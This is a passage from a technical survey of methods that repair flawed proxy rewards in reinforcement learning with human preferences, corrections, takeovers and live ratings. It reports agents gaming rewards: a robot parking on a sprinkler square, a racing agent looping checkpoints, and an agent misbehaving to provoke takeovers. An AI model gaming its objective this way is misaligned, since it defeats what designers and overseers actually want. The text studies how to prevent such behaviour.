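The preference loss sums, over all pairs, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each choice. For the pair above, the correction reduces this loss from 4.0 to 0.13. L⁺ is the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over the pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, where g(A) and g(B) are the total corrections to runs A and B. This discourages changes to a reward that was working. L⁻ is the average, over the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, of the squared correction to the preferred run only. Raising B, the preferred run in the pair above, by 6 therefore adds 36 to the sum used to compute L⁻, while lowering A by 6 adds nothing.

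The loss suits proxies that are too optimistic, meaning they overrate some behaviour but underrate none. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, most known cases of reward hacking are of this kind, as when a racing agent circles through the same checkpoints for points and never finishes. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink as the method collects more pairs that the proxy ranked correctly, so enough preferences can still raise a reward that was too low.

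A single comparison can be enough to correct the agent's choice. In a small example, an agent chooses one of 100 actions. The proxy reward ranks a bad action highest and the best action second, and the reference policy always takes a third action that is better than the bad one but worse than the best. Comparing the agent's action with the reference action moves the bad action down the ranking, which leaves the best action on top. Comparing random pairs would take 50 comparisons on average before the bad action came up.

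The method gets stuck in a variation of the same example. If the proxy's second choice is better than the reference action but not the best available, the next preference confirms the proxy's ranking. The method then makes no further changes, and the agent never tries the best action.

### Tests with hidden true rewards

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks. They replaced Riverraid with a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. One square contains a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered while the robot is there, so an agent rewarded for how watered the tomatoes look goes to that square and stays.

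| Task | Fault in the proxy | Source of the reference policy | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Glucose | Counts the cost of treatment instead of health risk | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Imitates a few runs of a human driving model | 361 |
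| Tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Learned to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

Pan and colleagues used a glucose proxy that measured health risk and ignored cost, and the proxy here does the reverse. The numbers of preferences are square numbers because the method compares every run from one policy with every run from the other. In the traffic task, 19 runs of each policy make 361 pairs.

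All of these preferences came from a simulated labeler rather than a person. It computed the true return of both runs and chose between them using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it made occasional mistakes but always judged by the right objective. Even at ten seconds per answer, labeling one round of the COVID task would take a person more than 17 hours.

The comparison included five other methods:

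- training on the unrepaired proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, using the form of the penalty that gave the highest true reward
- learning a reward from scratch, with questions about the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most
- learning a reward from scratch while staying close to the reference policy
- residual reward modelling, a method that Cao and colleagues published in 2025, which also adds a learned correction to the proxy but uses the ordinary preference loss and compares runs of the current policy with each other
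- residual reward modelling with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

The researchers ran each method with three random seeds and scaled the true returns so that the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1. After two rounds, PBRR scored well above all the other methods on every task except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. With more preferences, some other methods matched PBRR on some tasks, but none surpassed it. PBRR also outperformed the reference policy on every task.

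A score on this scale understates the share of the loss that the repair recovers if the unrepaired proxy leads to a policy worse than the reference. If the unrepaired proxy's policy scores −1 and the repaired proxy's policy scores 0.8, the repair recovers 1.8 of the 2 points lost, a share of 0.9.

Three seeds are few for methods whose results vary so much, and the researchers later added six more. Across all nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than every competing method in at least one round on three of the tasks. On the traffic task, the methods performed too similarly to rank. No competing method was significantly better than PBRR on any task after the first preferences were collected. However, the extra seeds covered fewer rounds than the original three on every task except the tomato task.

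The tomato task shows why the other methods had trouble. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, which waters it. The reward model was trained from scratch, and in many of its training pairs the better run had visited more squares with tomatoes. After 1,800 preferences, it gave a reward for being on such a square, and the agent stood on one tomato for the whole episode.

With residual reward modelling, the agent headed for the sprinkler from the start and passed a few tomatoes on the way. The method compared only the agent's own runs, so the preferences rewarded those few tomatoes but contained no information about the others in the garden. Cao and colleagues had good results with this method on robot tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the proxy rewards in those tasks already led the robot some way towards the goal, so its own runs covered the situations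 that mattered.

### What the repair depends on

In further experiments, PBRR was less stable and earned less reward on all four tasks when the ordinary preference loss replaced its three-part loss. In the tomato garden, this version gave high rewards to the places the reference policy visited, and the agent stopped exploring the others. Residual reward modelling with the three-part loss matched PBRR only in traffic, so the choice of comparisons matters too.

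When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the reference policy with a randomly initialised one, the results were largely unchanged. The reference runs have to differ from the agent's in useful ways but need not be good. This is an advantage over penalising the agent for departing from the reference policy, which ties it to whatever that policy does.

The written proxy reward had to contain some information. The method failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when it started from a random neural network instead of the proxy. Proxies that were too pessimistic still worked, although repairing them took more preferences in the tomato task.

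Doubling the simulated labeler's temperature setting, which made its answers noisier, also reduced performance in the tomato task. A choice the labeler used to get right 90% of the time was then right only 75% of the time. Raising the temperature by 10% had no visible effect.

Besides using a simulated labeler, the researchers chose the learning rate, network size and similar settings using preferences that included runs of a policy trained on the true reward. A designer would lack both advantages. The researchers tuned the settings this way for methods that repair the proxy and for methods that start from scratch, so it doesn't obviously favour PBRR over the other methods, but it may make all of them look better than they would in practice.

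A repaired reward is still a proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the final rewards for longer than during the repair. In the traffic and COVID tasks, performance stayed the same or improved, but in the glucose task it eventually got worse. The preferences had corrected the faults that policies exposed during the repair, and further training probably exposed others. Pan and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Riverraid, where more training on a fixed proxy first improved performance and then reduced it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise stopping after the same number of training steps as in the repair. A designer could also collect another round of preferences on the new policy's behaviour, though this would take more human time.

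As in the ambulance example, g cannot distinguish between situations that look the same in the simulator. If the public's patience with a lockdown depended on an election that the simulator does not represent, g could learn an average penalty for lockdowns from people's preferences, but not when that penalty should be high.

### No worse than the reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the best policy for the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. It then no longer counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and it cannot form a hackable pair with the reference policy under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

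The proof depends on regret, which is the return that a run loses by departing from the best possible actions. Under the repaired reward, the best policy's runs have no regret, so none of them is worse than any run of the reference policy. People have already compared all these runs, because the same policy also came up in the previous round. If the repaired reward is consistent with all their answers, then none of the best policy's runs is worse than a reference run under the true objective either. The policy is therefore at least as good as the reference policy on average.

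Several assumptions are necessary for this argument:

- People choose the run with less regret every time and never make a mistake.
- They compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other.
- The repaired reward fits all of their answers.
- Training finds the best policy for the repaired reward.
- The weights on L⁺ and L⁻ shrink to zero.

The experiments don't meet the first of these, because the labeler was noisy and judged by total reward. A glucose episode has 5,760 steps, so comparing every possible run isn't feasible.

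Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem does not ensure that the policy ever stops changing, and a policy can meet the guarantee while falling far short of the best, as in the changed version of the example with 100 actions. If the reference policy is random, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than chance, so it does not explain the good experimental results with a random reference policy.

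A different version of PBRR has a stronger guarantee. When comparing the current policy with the reference policy would be uninformative, it instead compares the two policies about which the preferences leave the most uncertainty. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features, the total shortfall of the policies it tries over T rounds grows roughly with √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not use this version in the four main tasks because finding the most uncertain pair is intractable there.

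### Asking for more than a preference

A preference between two long runs doesn't show which moment made the difference. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) presents ITERS, a method in which people point out such moments directly. A person looks at the agent's best runs during training, marks a stretch of bad behaviour and explains what is wrong with it by giving a feature of the situation, a sequence of actions, or a rule.

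A program then generates 10,000 variations on the marked stretch, keeping whatever the explanation mentions and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these variations to predict how often the person has marked similar behaviour, and the agent receives a penalty in proportion to the prediction. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty is meant to change which policy is best.

One of the three test tasks was a grid world with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 1 for each step forward, and no penalty for turning. For an agent four steps from the goal, reaching it is worth 1 − 4 = −3 before discounting, while turning on the spot forever is worth 0, so the agent turned. After an average of three marked stretches, each with four turns in a row, it learned to reach the goal about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

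A stock-management task whose reward left out delivery costs needed an average of 4.34 marked stretches. A highway task whose reward did not penalise lane changes needed an average of 123.33, because there are many more ways to change lanes too often. The researchers ran each task with three random seeds.

These counts are much smaller than the hundreds or thousands of preferences in PBRR, but each answer contained much more information. For the stock task, the explanation was a rule against ordering more than five times in seven days. Someone who can state this rule could almost write the missing part of the reward. A simulated user marked the behaviour according to fixed rules, and Gajcin and colleagues left a study with people for later. The strength of the penalty also needed tuning. In the grid world, the strongest setting did not work fastest, possibly because it also penalised good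 behaviour.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. The agent infers which true objectives could have led a sensible designer to write this reward for the situations they had in mind. It can then be careful in situations the designer may not have considered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this method assumes the written reward already produces nearly optimal behaviour, and rewarding average speed does not. In an active version from 2018, the designer chooses between two reward functions. According to Gajcin and colleagues, the designer must already know every component of the reward and understand its effects. A designer who had never thought of political cost could not choose a reward function that includes it. Other methods use an imperfect reward and also ask people for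 better actions.

### States that exist only in the simulator

The discussion so far has assumed an accurate simulator, but faults in the simulator can combine with faults in the reward. Some of the Riverraid agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on. Because the reward function rewarded survival and penalised shots, an agent could then earn a high reward by doing nothing. The same reward function was harmless in a game without the bug.

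*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows that even a reward function with no errors can fail in this way. In the paper's simple video game, a spaceship fires bullets at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and gains 10 for hitting a target, or 20 for hitting its centre. It learns its own simulator from experience and plans by trying out actions in it. The simulator predicts each pixel of the next picture from a small patch of the current one. The patch is too small to include a bullet just below a target, so after a hit the simulator draws a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game.

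A programmer who knows the rules would write a reward function that checks for the three correct explosions. This function is right about every picture the real game can produce, but it gives the garbled one no points, so the agent plans as if hitting a target were worthless. More data from the real game could not show how many points the garbled picture should get, because that picture never occurs there.

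Talvitie's solution is to run the simulator and the real game side by side with the same actions. The reward model then learns to predict, from the simulated picture, the reward the real game gave at that step. If the picture with the garbled explosion appears when the real game awards 20 points, the model learns to predict a reward of 20 for that picture.

He also derives a bound on how wrong the simulated returns can be:

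average error ≤ Σ γ^(t−1) × E|R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(z_t, a_t)|

Here s_t is the real state at step t, z_t is the simulated state after the same actions, R is the true reward and R̂ is the learned one. The sum runs over all the steps the agent plans ahead. The bound holds only if the real environment is deterministic and the planned actions don't depend on the state.

Earlier bounds, like the simulation lemma, count every wrong simulated state as a complete failure. In Talvitie's bound, a wrong state does no harm if its reward matches the real one, so a simulator could get every state wrong and still be good for planning.

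In the game with the small patches, the agent still failed with the programmer's reward function even after the simulator was trained to recover from its own earlier mistakes. It also did poorly with a reward model trained only on real pictures. When the reward model also learned from simulated pictures, the agent scored about as well as one that planned with a perfect simulator. Each result is an average over 50 trials.

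The rewards in this experiment came from the real game. If nobody had written down the objective, a person would have to judge the real run, and the reward model would have to learn that judgement from the paired simulated run. The reward model would fit only that simulator and would need retraining if the simulator changed, because the same picture might then represent a different event.

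## Corrective actions and live ratings alongside an imperfect reward

Preference-based repair changes the average-speed reward until merging scores higher than blocking the ramp. People can also leave the reward unchanged and correct the policy directly, by pointing to the moment when a car stops and choosing "accelerate" instead. The agent then learns from two signals that conflict on the ramp, and the training algorithm has to determine which takes priority.

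### How ICoPro combines corrections with a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents ICoPro, a method that uses both corrective actions and proxy rewards. It trains a Q-network, which estimates the return from each possible action, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Training cycles through three phases.

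The agent first acts for a while, and a program then extracts short clips from the recording. The clips are 10 steps long in a driving test and 25 in Atari games. For each clip, the labeler either accepts the behaviour or picks one step and supplies a better action. Over all of training, the labeler corrects at most 1% of the agent's steps.

The next phase fits the network to all the corrections collected so far. For a state s in which the labeler chose action a*, the margin loss is

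loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where m(a) is 0 for the labeler's action and 0.05 for every other action. Suppose the network estimates 0.60 for stopping on the ramp and 0.58 for accelerating, and the labeler chooses accelerating. The loss is 0.65 − 0.58 = 0.07. Training raises one estimate and lowers the other until accelerating leads by at least 0.05, at which point the loss is zero. The phase ends when the network picks the labeler's action in 98% of the corrected states.

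The margin loss only requires the labeler's action to have the highest estimated value. It doesn't set that value, so the estimates can keep whatever scale the proxy reward gives them.

In the last phase, the agent trains on the proxy reward. Each estimate moves towards the reward for the step plus γ times the best estimate in the next state. If a correction has raised the best estimate on the ramp from 0.60 to 0.64, the target for an action that leads onto the ramp rises by 0.99 × 0.04, or about 0.04. A correction therefore also affects steps that nobody reviewed. The proxy reward pushes the estimate for accelerating back down, so the algorithm keeps applying the margin loss to the stored corrections.

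It also applies the loss to pseudo-labels. In states without a correction, the pseudo-label is the action that an earlier copy of the network rates highest, and training treats it as if the labeler had chosen it. Pseudo-labels stop the policy from changing abruptly, but they contain no new information about what people want. If the earlier copy tended to make a particular mistake, pseudo-labels help to preserve it.

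### Results on a highway and in Atari games

In the driving test, a car shared a five-lane highway with 40 other vehicles. The labeler was a program trained on a reward for high speed and lane changes, with penalties for low speed and crashes. The learner received a less complete reward. One version left out lane changes, another left out the penalty for low speed, and two covered only crashes.

With 1,500 corrections over 150,000 steps, ICoPro came close to the labeler's driving across these proxies. Rainbow, a standard algorithm that learned from the proxy alone, was unstable and often settled on worse driving. The labeler's reward included things that the learner's lacked, and the corrections made up for that omission. A simpler method without the pseudo-labels or the separate fitting phase did about as well on the highway.

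The Atari tests used the game's points as the true objective, while the proxy reward depended only on whether points went up or down. In Hero, for example, rescuing a miner is worth 1,000 points and shooting a creature 50, but the proxy gives 1 for each. The labelers were again programs. The table shows average scores over five random seeds and the recovered shares, calculated with the labeler's score as the ceiling.

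| Game | Corrections (few / many) | Proxy alone | ICoPro, many corrections | Labeler | Share, few | Share, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 2,000 / 8,000 | 707 | 1,275 | 1,072 | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Boxing | 500 / 2,000 | 2 | 62 | 66 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,000 / 8,000 | 1,774 | 3,188 | 3,540 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Frostbite | 2,000 / 8,000 | 2,766 | 4,818 | 5,648 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
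| Alien | 2,000 / 8,000 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,909 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Hero | 8,000 / 16,000 | 19,414 | 23,344 | 26,866 | −0.21 | 0.53 |
| Battlezone | 2,000 / 8,000 | 17,058 | 20,030 | 24,485 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

These shares overstate how much the guidance compensated for the simplified reward. The Atari labelers had trained on the same reward as the learner, so they could not have learned from it that a miner matters more than a creature. They had simply trained for longer, between 4 and 10 million steps compared with the learner's 2 million (500,000 in Boxing). A good part of the gap between the learner and the labeler therefore comes from training time, and closing that part reflects faster learning rather than compensation for a flawed reward.

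In Seaquest, the learner outscored the labeler, which had stopped training before reaching its best possible score. The learner copied the labeler on fewer than 1% of steps. Those were the most useful steps to copy, because in each clip the simulated labeler corrected the action it judged furthest below its own choice. On the other steps, the reward could still lead the learner to better actions than the labeler's. Imitating the corrections without the reward scored only 758 to 790, so neither signal would have been enough alone. A share above 1 means the labeler's score was too low a ceiling, not that guidance recovered more than the proxy had lost.

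In Hero, however, ICoPro with 8,000 corrections averaged 17,863, below the 19,414 that Rainbow earned from the proxy alone. One possible reason is that a network trained on few corrections may apply them in similar-looking states where they are wrong, and the pseudo-labels can then reinforce the mistake. Another is that ICoPro lacks the component of Rainbow that makes the agent explore and relies on corrections for new behaviour, so with few corrections it may have explored too little. The average also varied by about 2,200 points between seeds, so the difference could be due to chance.

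The reward helped more in some games than in others. In Alien, with 8,000 corrections, plain behavioural cloning scored the same as ICoPro (2,360). In Boxing, imitation scored at most 25, compared with 62 for ICoPro.

### Noisy labelers and real people

Jiang and colleagues also made the corrections worse in two ways, one of which was to replace some of them with random actions in highway driving, Boxing and Seaquest. ICoPro performed well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random, and with half random it could still do much better than the labeler it was learning from.

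The other test used weaker labelers, which chose poorly both when to correct and what to do instead. The learner overcame this in most cases. But more corrections from a weak labeler tended to make the result worse, which did not generally happen with the random errors. A weak labeler repeats the same mistakes, so they don't cancel out as data accumulates, the way random ones partly do.

A small study with real people used 500 corrections each for Pong and the highway. The highway reward only penalised crashes, but the instructions asked people to drive as fast as possible, avoid crashes and overtake where they could. The trained car averaged a speed of 29.0 out of 30, which Rainbow never achieved with that reward, so people clearly supplied the incentive to drive fast that the designers had left out. The car still crashed in 22% of episodes, but a car trained by cloning the same corrections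 without the reward was slower (27.9) and crashed in 41%.

In Pong, the agent won by an average of 7.8 points, whereas an agent trained by cloning the corrections lost by 11.3. The simulated labeler could win by the maximum margin, but it tended to catch the ball with the corner of the paddle. The agent trained by people used more of the paddle's surface, as a human player would.

### Errors that the person and the reward share

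Jiang and colleagues expect human feedback and the proxy reward to correct each other's errors because they probably go wrong in different situations. Suppose the proxy reward favours the wrong action in 20 of 100 states. If a person errs in 10% of states, independently of the reward's errors, they will be wrong in 2 of those 20, so their corrections can fix the other 18. If the person shares the designer's misconception in half of the 20, corrections can fix only 10.

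Both people could be equally accurate overall. The one whose errors are independent also makes 8 mistakes in the other 80 states, for a total of 10. The one who shares the misconception could make none there and still total 10. A labeler's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show how much their corrections will help.

The person's 8 mistakes in states where the reward was right are also a danger. If the algorithm always sides with the person, it gets 10 states wrong, as many as it would with no reward at all. To get only 2 wrong, it would have to side with whichever signal is right in each state, and the training data doesn't show which one that is. ICoPro reduces the danger by letting the labeler accept a clip without correcting anything.

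The experiments support the claim when the labeler's errors are unrelated to the proxy's. The random-noise test is an easy case because random actions don't tend to be wrong in the same states as the proxy. None of the tests measured how often the labeler and the proxy were wrong together. This could well happen in practice, for instance if the labeler's screen shows only the highway and not the ramp. The labeler would then see fast, smooth traffic and approve of it for the same reason the designer chose average speed. Jiang and colleagues leave it to future work to develop a theory of which errors the method can tolerate in each signal.

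### What a takeover tells the learner

A person correcting a recording supplies a single better action. During a live takeover, the algorithm can record the action the agent proposed, the action the person took instead, and when the person stepped in. Methods differ in which of these they use, and so in what they assume about the person.

Imitation methods such as HG-DAgger train the agent to copy the person's action, assuming that it is a good one. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, the car learns to slam on the brakes. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLIF* that it would be better to learn to stay out of such situations. Their method learns from when the person takes over. It gives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and the agent learns to avoid takeovers. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an action that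 leads to a takeover ten steps later is worth about −0.90, so the penalty also discourages the earlier choices that led to the takeover.

RLIF assumes that people step in when the agent is doing badly and leave it alone otherwise. In the tests, a simulated expert usually stepped in when its action was better than the agent's by more than a set margin, according to a value function that could be more reliable than the expert's own skill. The table gives final scores with the weakest experts, on a scale where a very good expert scores 100.

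| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The walking policy scored five times as high as the expert that took over from it. Almost all of that gain disappeared when the takeovers came at random moments, so the useful information was in the expert's judgement of when to step in. In hopping, random timing caused a smaller loss, but results varied widely between runs. The policy also got worse when the researchers made the value function less accurate.

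Luo and colleagues derive a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(shortfall of the judge, shortfall of the expert) + δε / (1 − γ)

The judge is the policy behind the value function, δ is the margin the expert tolerates, and ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the judge or the expert. If the judge falls short by 5 points and the expert by 60, with δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 5 + 5 = 10. The corresponding limit for imitation includes only the expert's shortfall, so it is 60 + 5 = 65. The result assumes that neither the judge's nor the expert's own behaviour would trigger a takeover.

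A robot arm trained with a real operator learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding every time after 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success. But the operator has to step in for every kind of bad behaviour. If a safety driver takes over only when a crash is near, a car that never leaves its parking space earns a perfect return because the driver never has to take over.

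### Giving values to human actions

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, instead tried giving the agent a reward of +1 for each step the person controlled. The agent learned nothing useful, because its best strategy was to misbehave until the person took over. The researchers couldn't balance this with −1 for the agent's rejected action, because that action never took place and nobody knew what would have followed it.

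Their method, PVP, which first appeared in 2023, sets Q-estimates directly by training the estimate for the person's action towards +1 and the estimate for the rejected action towards −1. All other steps have a reward of zero, so their estimates come from the steps that follow. A step that leads to a state where the best action is worth 1 gets a target of 0.99, and a step ten moves earlier gets about 0.90. The agent no longer gains by provoking a takeover, because the action that provoked it has a low value.

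PVP assumes that the person stays attentive and always demonstrates the desired action. Under those conditions, it needed little data. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, the agent reached its destination in 86% of test episodes after 40,000 steps, of which the person controlled 37%. The success rate was 47% for IWR and 5% for HG-DAgger. TD3, the algorithm PVP builds on, succeeded in 70% of episodes after a million steps with the simulator's own reward. It crashed about 1,740 times in training, compared with 77 for PVP.

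Adding the simulator's reward to PVP lowered success from 86% to 76% in MetaDrive, and from 73% to 47% in CARLA. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward might not match what people want. The scales also conflict, since a successful drive in MetaDrive earns a total of about 350, while PVP pulls its value estimates towards 1 and −1. The ICoPro paper gives a similar reason for PVP's weak results in its Atari tests, where adding the proxy reward helped in some games and hurt in others. The drops in MetaDrive and CARLA come from very few runs, because each run needs a person, so they are weak evidence that a reward and takeovers work badly together.

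### When the reward and the person disagree

A takeover can also count as a preference. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, assume only that the person's action is better than the one the agent proposed. Training moves the policy towards the first and away from the second, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the task reward. The strength of the push depends on a gate β, which is a second network trained towards

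β = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q(s, human action) − Q(s, agent's current action)))

The critic Q learns from the task reward. If Q is 0.8 for the person's action and 0.2 for the policy's current action, the gate's target is 0.65. The target falls to 0.5 if the policy's action reaches the same value as the person's, and it is 0 in states where nobody has taken over.

The researchers compared six ways of using takeovers on a real robot arm. A camera-based classifier gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The table shows the success rates (%) without an operator.

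| Method | Use of takeovers | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitation, no reward | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| HACO | Value estimates, no reward | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| PVP, adapted to use the reward | Value estimates | 100 | 32 | 34 |
| HIL-SERL | Extra experience | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| SiLRI | Imitation added to reinforcement learning | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| OHP-RL | Preferences | 100 | 70 | 68 |

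Without the task reward, OHP-RL's success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%, so the preferences couldn't replace the reward. The reward was also incomplete, since a robot trained without the preferences tended to hurry and slide in from the side, which can tip the bell over. The operator's takeovers taught the robot to press from above.

In another test, the operator made the corrections less precise by only moving the arm away from danger instead of towards the goal. OHP-RL's success with the sandbag dropped from 68% to 52%, while SiLRI's dropped from 66% to 30%. Moving the arm away from danger is still better than the action it replaces, but it is a poor action to imitate.

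In *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026), the critic alone determines which action the policy imitates. For each stored state, it rates the stored action, which may have come from a person, and the action the policy would take now, and the policy imitates the one with the higher rating. The critic learns from the rewards that actually followed each stored sequence of actions, so a takeover that led to success gets a high rating right away. The person can make mistakes as long as some takeovers succeed and the critic's ratings distinguish them from the rest.

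On a real robot, this method inserted a USB plug with 99% success after 30 minutes of training, starting from 20 demonstrations. HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. Wang and Wang plan separate tests of the critic and the selection rule but don't report any, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. They acknowledge that an inaccurate critic can pick the wrong action, especially early in training.

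The reward for plug insertion is hard to fault, because the plug is either in or not. On the ramp, selective imitation would fail because a critic trained on average speed rates stopping higher than the person's merge. The policy would then imitate its own action, stopping, and the correction would have no effect. OHP-RL's gate would weaken the correction without removing it, since the gate's target is still 0.27 when the critic rates the person's action lower by 1.

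The choice of method depends on whether the reward or the human guidance is more likely to be wrong. Using the critic to override the person protects the policy from human mistakes only where the reward is right. RLIF and PVP don't use the reward, so a fault in it can't affect them, but nothing in their training corrects the person's mistakes.

### Live ratings: compensation or speed?

People can also rate the agent while it acts. In *GUIDE* (2024), by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, a person watches the agent and moves a mouse pointer up or down a scale to show how well it is doing. The program shifts the rating back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and adds it to the environment's reward:

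reward = rating + environment reward

Fifty people with no special training each guided agents for ten minutes per task. A network learned to predict each person's ratings, then replaced the person for another ten minutes. In one task, the agent searches a maze for treasure, earning 10 points for finding it and losing 1 for each step. In another, with the same rewards, it chases an opponent through a maze. The third is a version of bowling.

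In the two maze tasks, guided agents had success rates up to 30% higher than agents trained on the environment's reward alone, and they reached the same level in half the time. In bowling, where each roll earns points, guidance made little difference.

This looks like faster learning. The maze reward already describes the whole task, which is to find the treasure quickly, but the agent rarely earns it at the start. Ratings give the agent feedback on how well it is exploring as it searches. The guided agents explored the maze faster during the first ten minutes, but later the unguided ones explored at a similar rate. The experiment used a program that rewarded exploration and closeness to the target as an upper bound, so the ratings didn't depend on anything that only a person could know. The runs lasted 20 minutes, so it is unclear whether the unguided agents would eventually have caught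 up in success rate too.

Unlike potential-based shaping, ratings added in this way can also change which policy is best. They could therefore compensate for a missing part of the reward, such as a penalty for entering a room the robot should stay out of, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. But if the ratings for exploring outweigh the penalty for each step, an agent could earn more by wandering than by finding the treasure.

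Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) tried both uses in *CueLearner* with another form of guidance, in which people say how to change an action, such as "more to the left". A network learns to predict this advice and applies it repeatedly to the agent's action until the changes become very small. For a limited period of training, the network guides every second episode, and then the agent continues with the reward alone. In simulated billiards, 500 to 1,000 pieces of advice cut the number of training steps by about a third. In a navigation task where the reward alone was ineffective, 350 to 500 pieces were enough for the agent to learn. Both rewards described the task correctly, so the advice only helped the agent find them.

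The same network can also adjust a finished policy's actions after training, when the user's preferences have changed. The original reward doesn't reflect the new preferences, so here the advice does compensate for it. Schiavi and colleagues found that this took about as many labels as learning a residual policy from ideal corrections, although each piece of advice was less precise. Simulated labelers gave the advice in most of their experiments. When people gave it for a navigation policy that later ran on a real robot, 500 labels took 40 minutes.

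## Errors and costs of human guidance

Simulated labelers gave most of the advice in the CueLearner experiments and were used instead of people in the main tests of blind-spot models, Preference-Based Reward Repair and ICoPro. Real people hesitate, misjudge what a robot can do, give praise as encouragement, and have to be paid for their time.

### When people take over from a robot

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) reports a pilot study of when people step in and how well they correct the robot. Eight people with experience in remote robot control supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs. To judge these takeovers, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, along with a value function V that estimates how close the robot is to success.

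Many simulated labelers step in when the robot's current action is much worse than an expert's, the rule Luo and colleagues used for most of their simulated experts in RLIF. The people in the pilot instead watched for a while and stepped in when the robot seemed to be making little progress. According to the reference value function, the robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, but its recent progress, V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}), was lower. The protocol may have encouraged people to step in this way, since it describes participants as intervening when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

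The corrections were also worse than many methods assume. The researchers divided the number of steps left to the goal after an action by the number left after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. If the best action leaves 20 steps to go, an average correction leaves about 63. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it started.

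These figures may understate the quality of the human corrections, because a value function trained on one way of doing a task can assign too low a value to another. People in the study often used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52% to 70% of corrections, so the takeovers contained useful information but also a lot of noise.

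### A more realistic simulated labeler

Teegavarapu and colleagues used these observations to build a new simulated labeler. It intervenes with one probability if V has risen by less than a set amount over the last k steps, and with another otherwise. Its corrections come from a half-trained policy that succeeds 50% to 70% of the time.

On human data held back from the fitting, this labeler identified 61% of the interventions, compared with 45% for the older rule based on the current action. But only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real (11.4% for the older rule), so it is still poor at predicting whether a particular person will intervene at a particular moment.

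The new simulated labeler was better at predicting which learning method would work best. Four people trained robots with six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs, and the new labeler ranked the methods in the same order as these human runs did. The older rule favoured HG-DAgger, while takeovers at random moments favoured HIL-SERL, so the choice of simulated labeler can determine which method appears to work best.

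The perfect score is limited evidence of general agreement, because the labeler's settings came from people using the same interface on tasks that included these two, and because two methods can keep the same order even if their success rates change greatly. RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed per run. RLIF had succeeded with a real operator on a peg-insertion task, so the short training time may have hurt it more than the human behaviour did.

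### Learning from clumsy corrections

If corrections are often poor, a robot shouldn't copy them exactly. Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on the pilot, treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore. The robot receives a small bonus for each human-controlled step, so it tries similar actions more often.

A bonus like this can backfire. When Peng and colleagues rewarded an agent for every step a person controlled, it learned to misbehave until someone took over. Q-OIL avoids this by training two value estimates:

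task target = r + γ × Q_task(s′)

optimistic target = r + b + γ × Q_task(s′)

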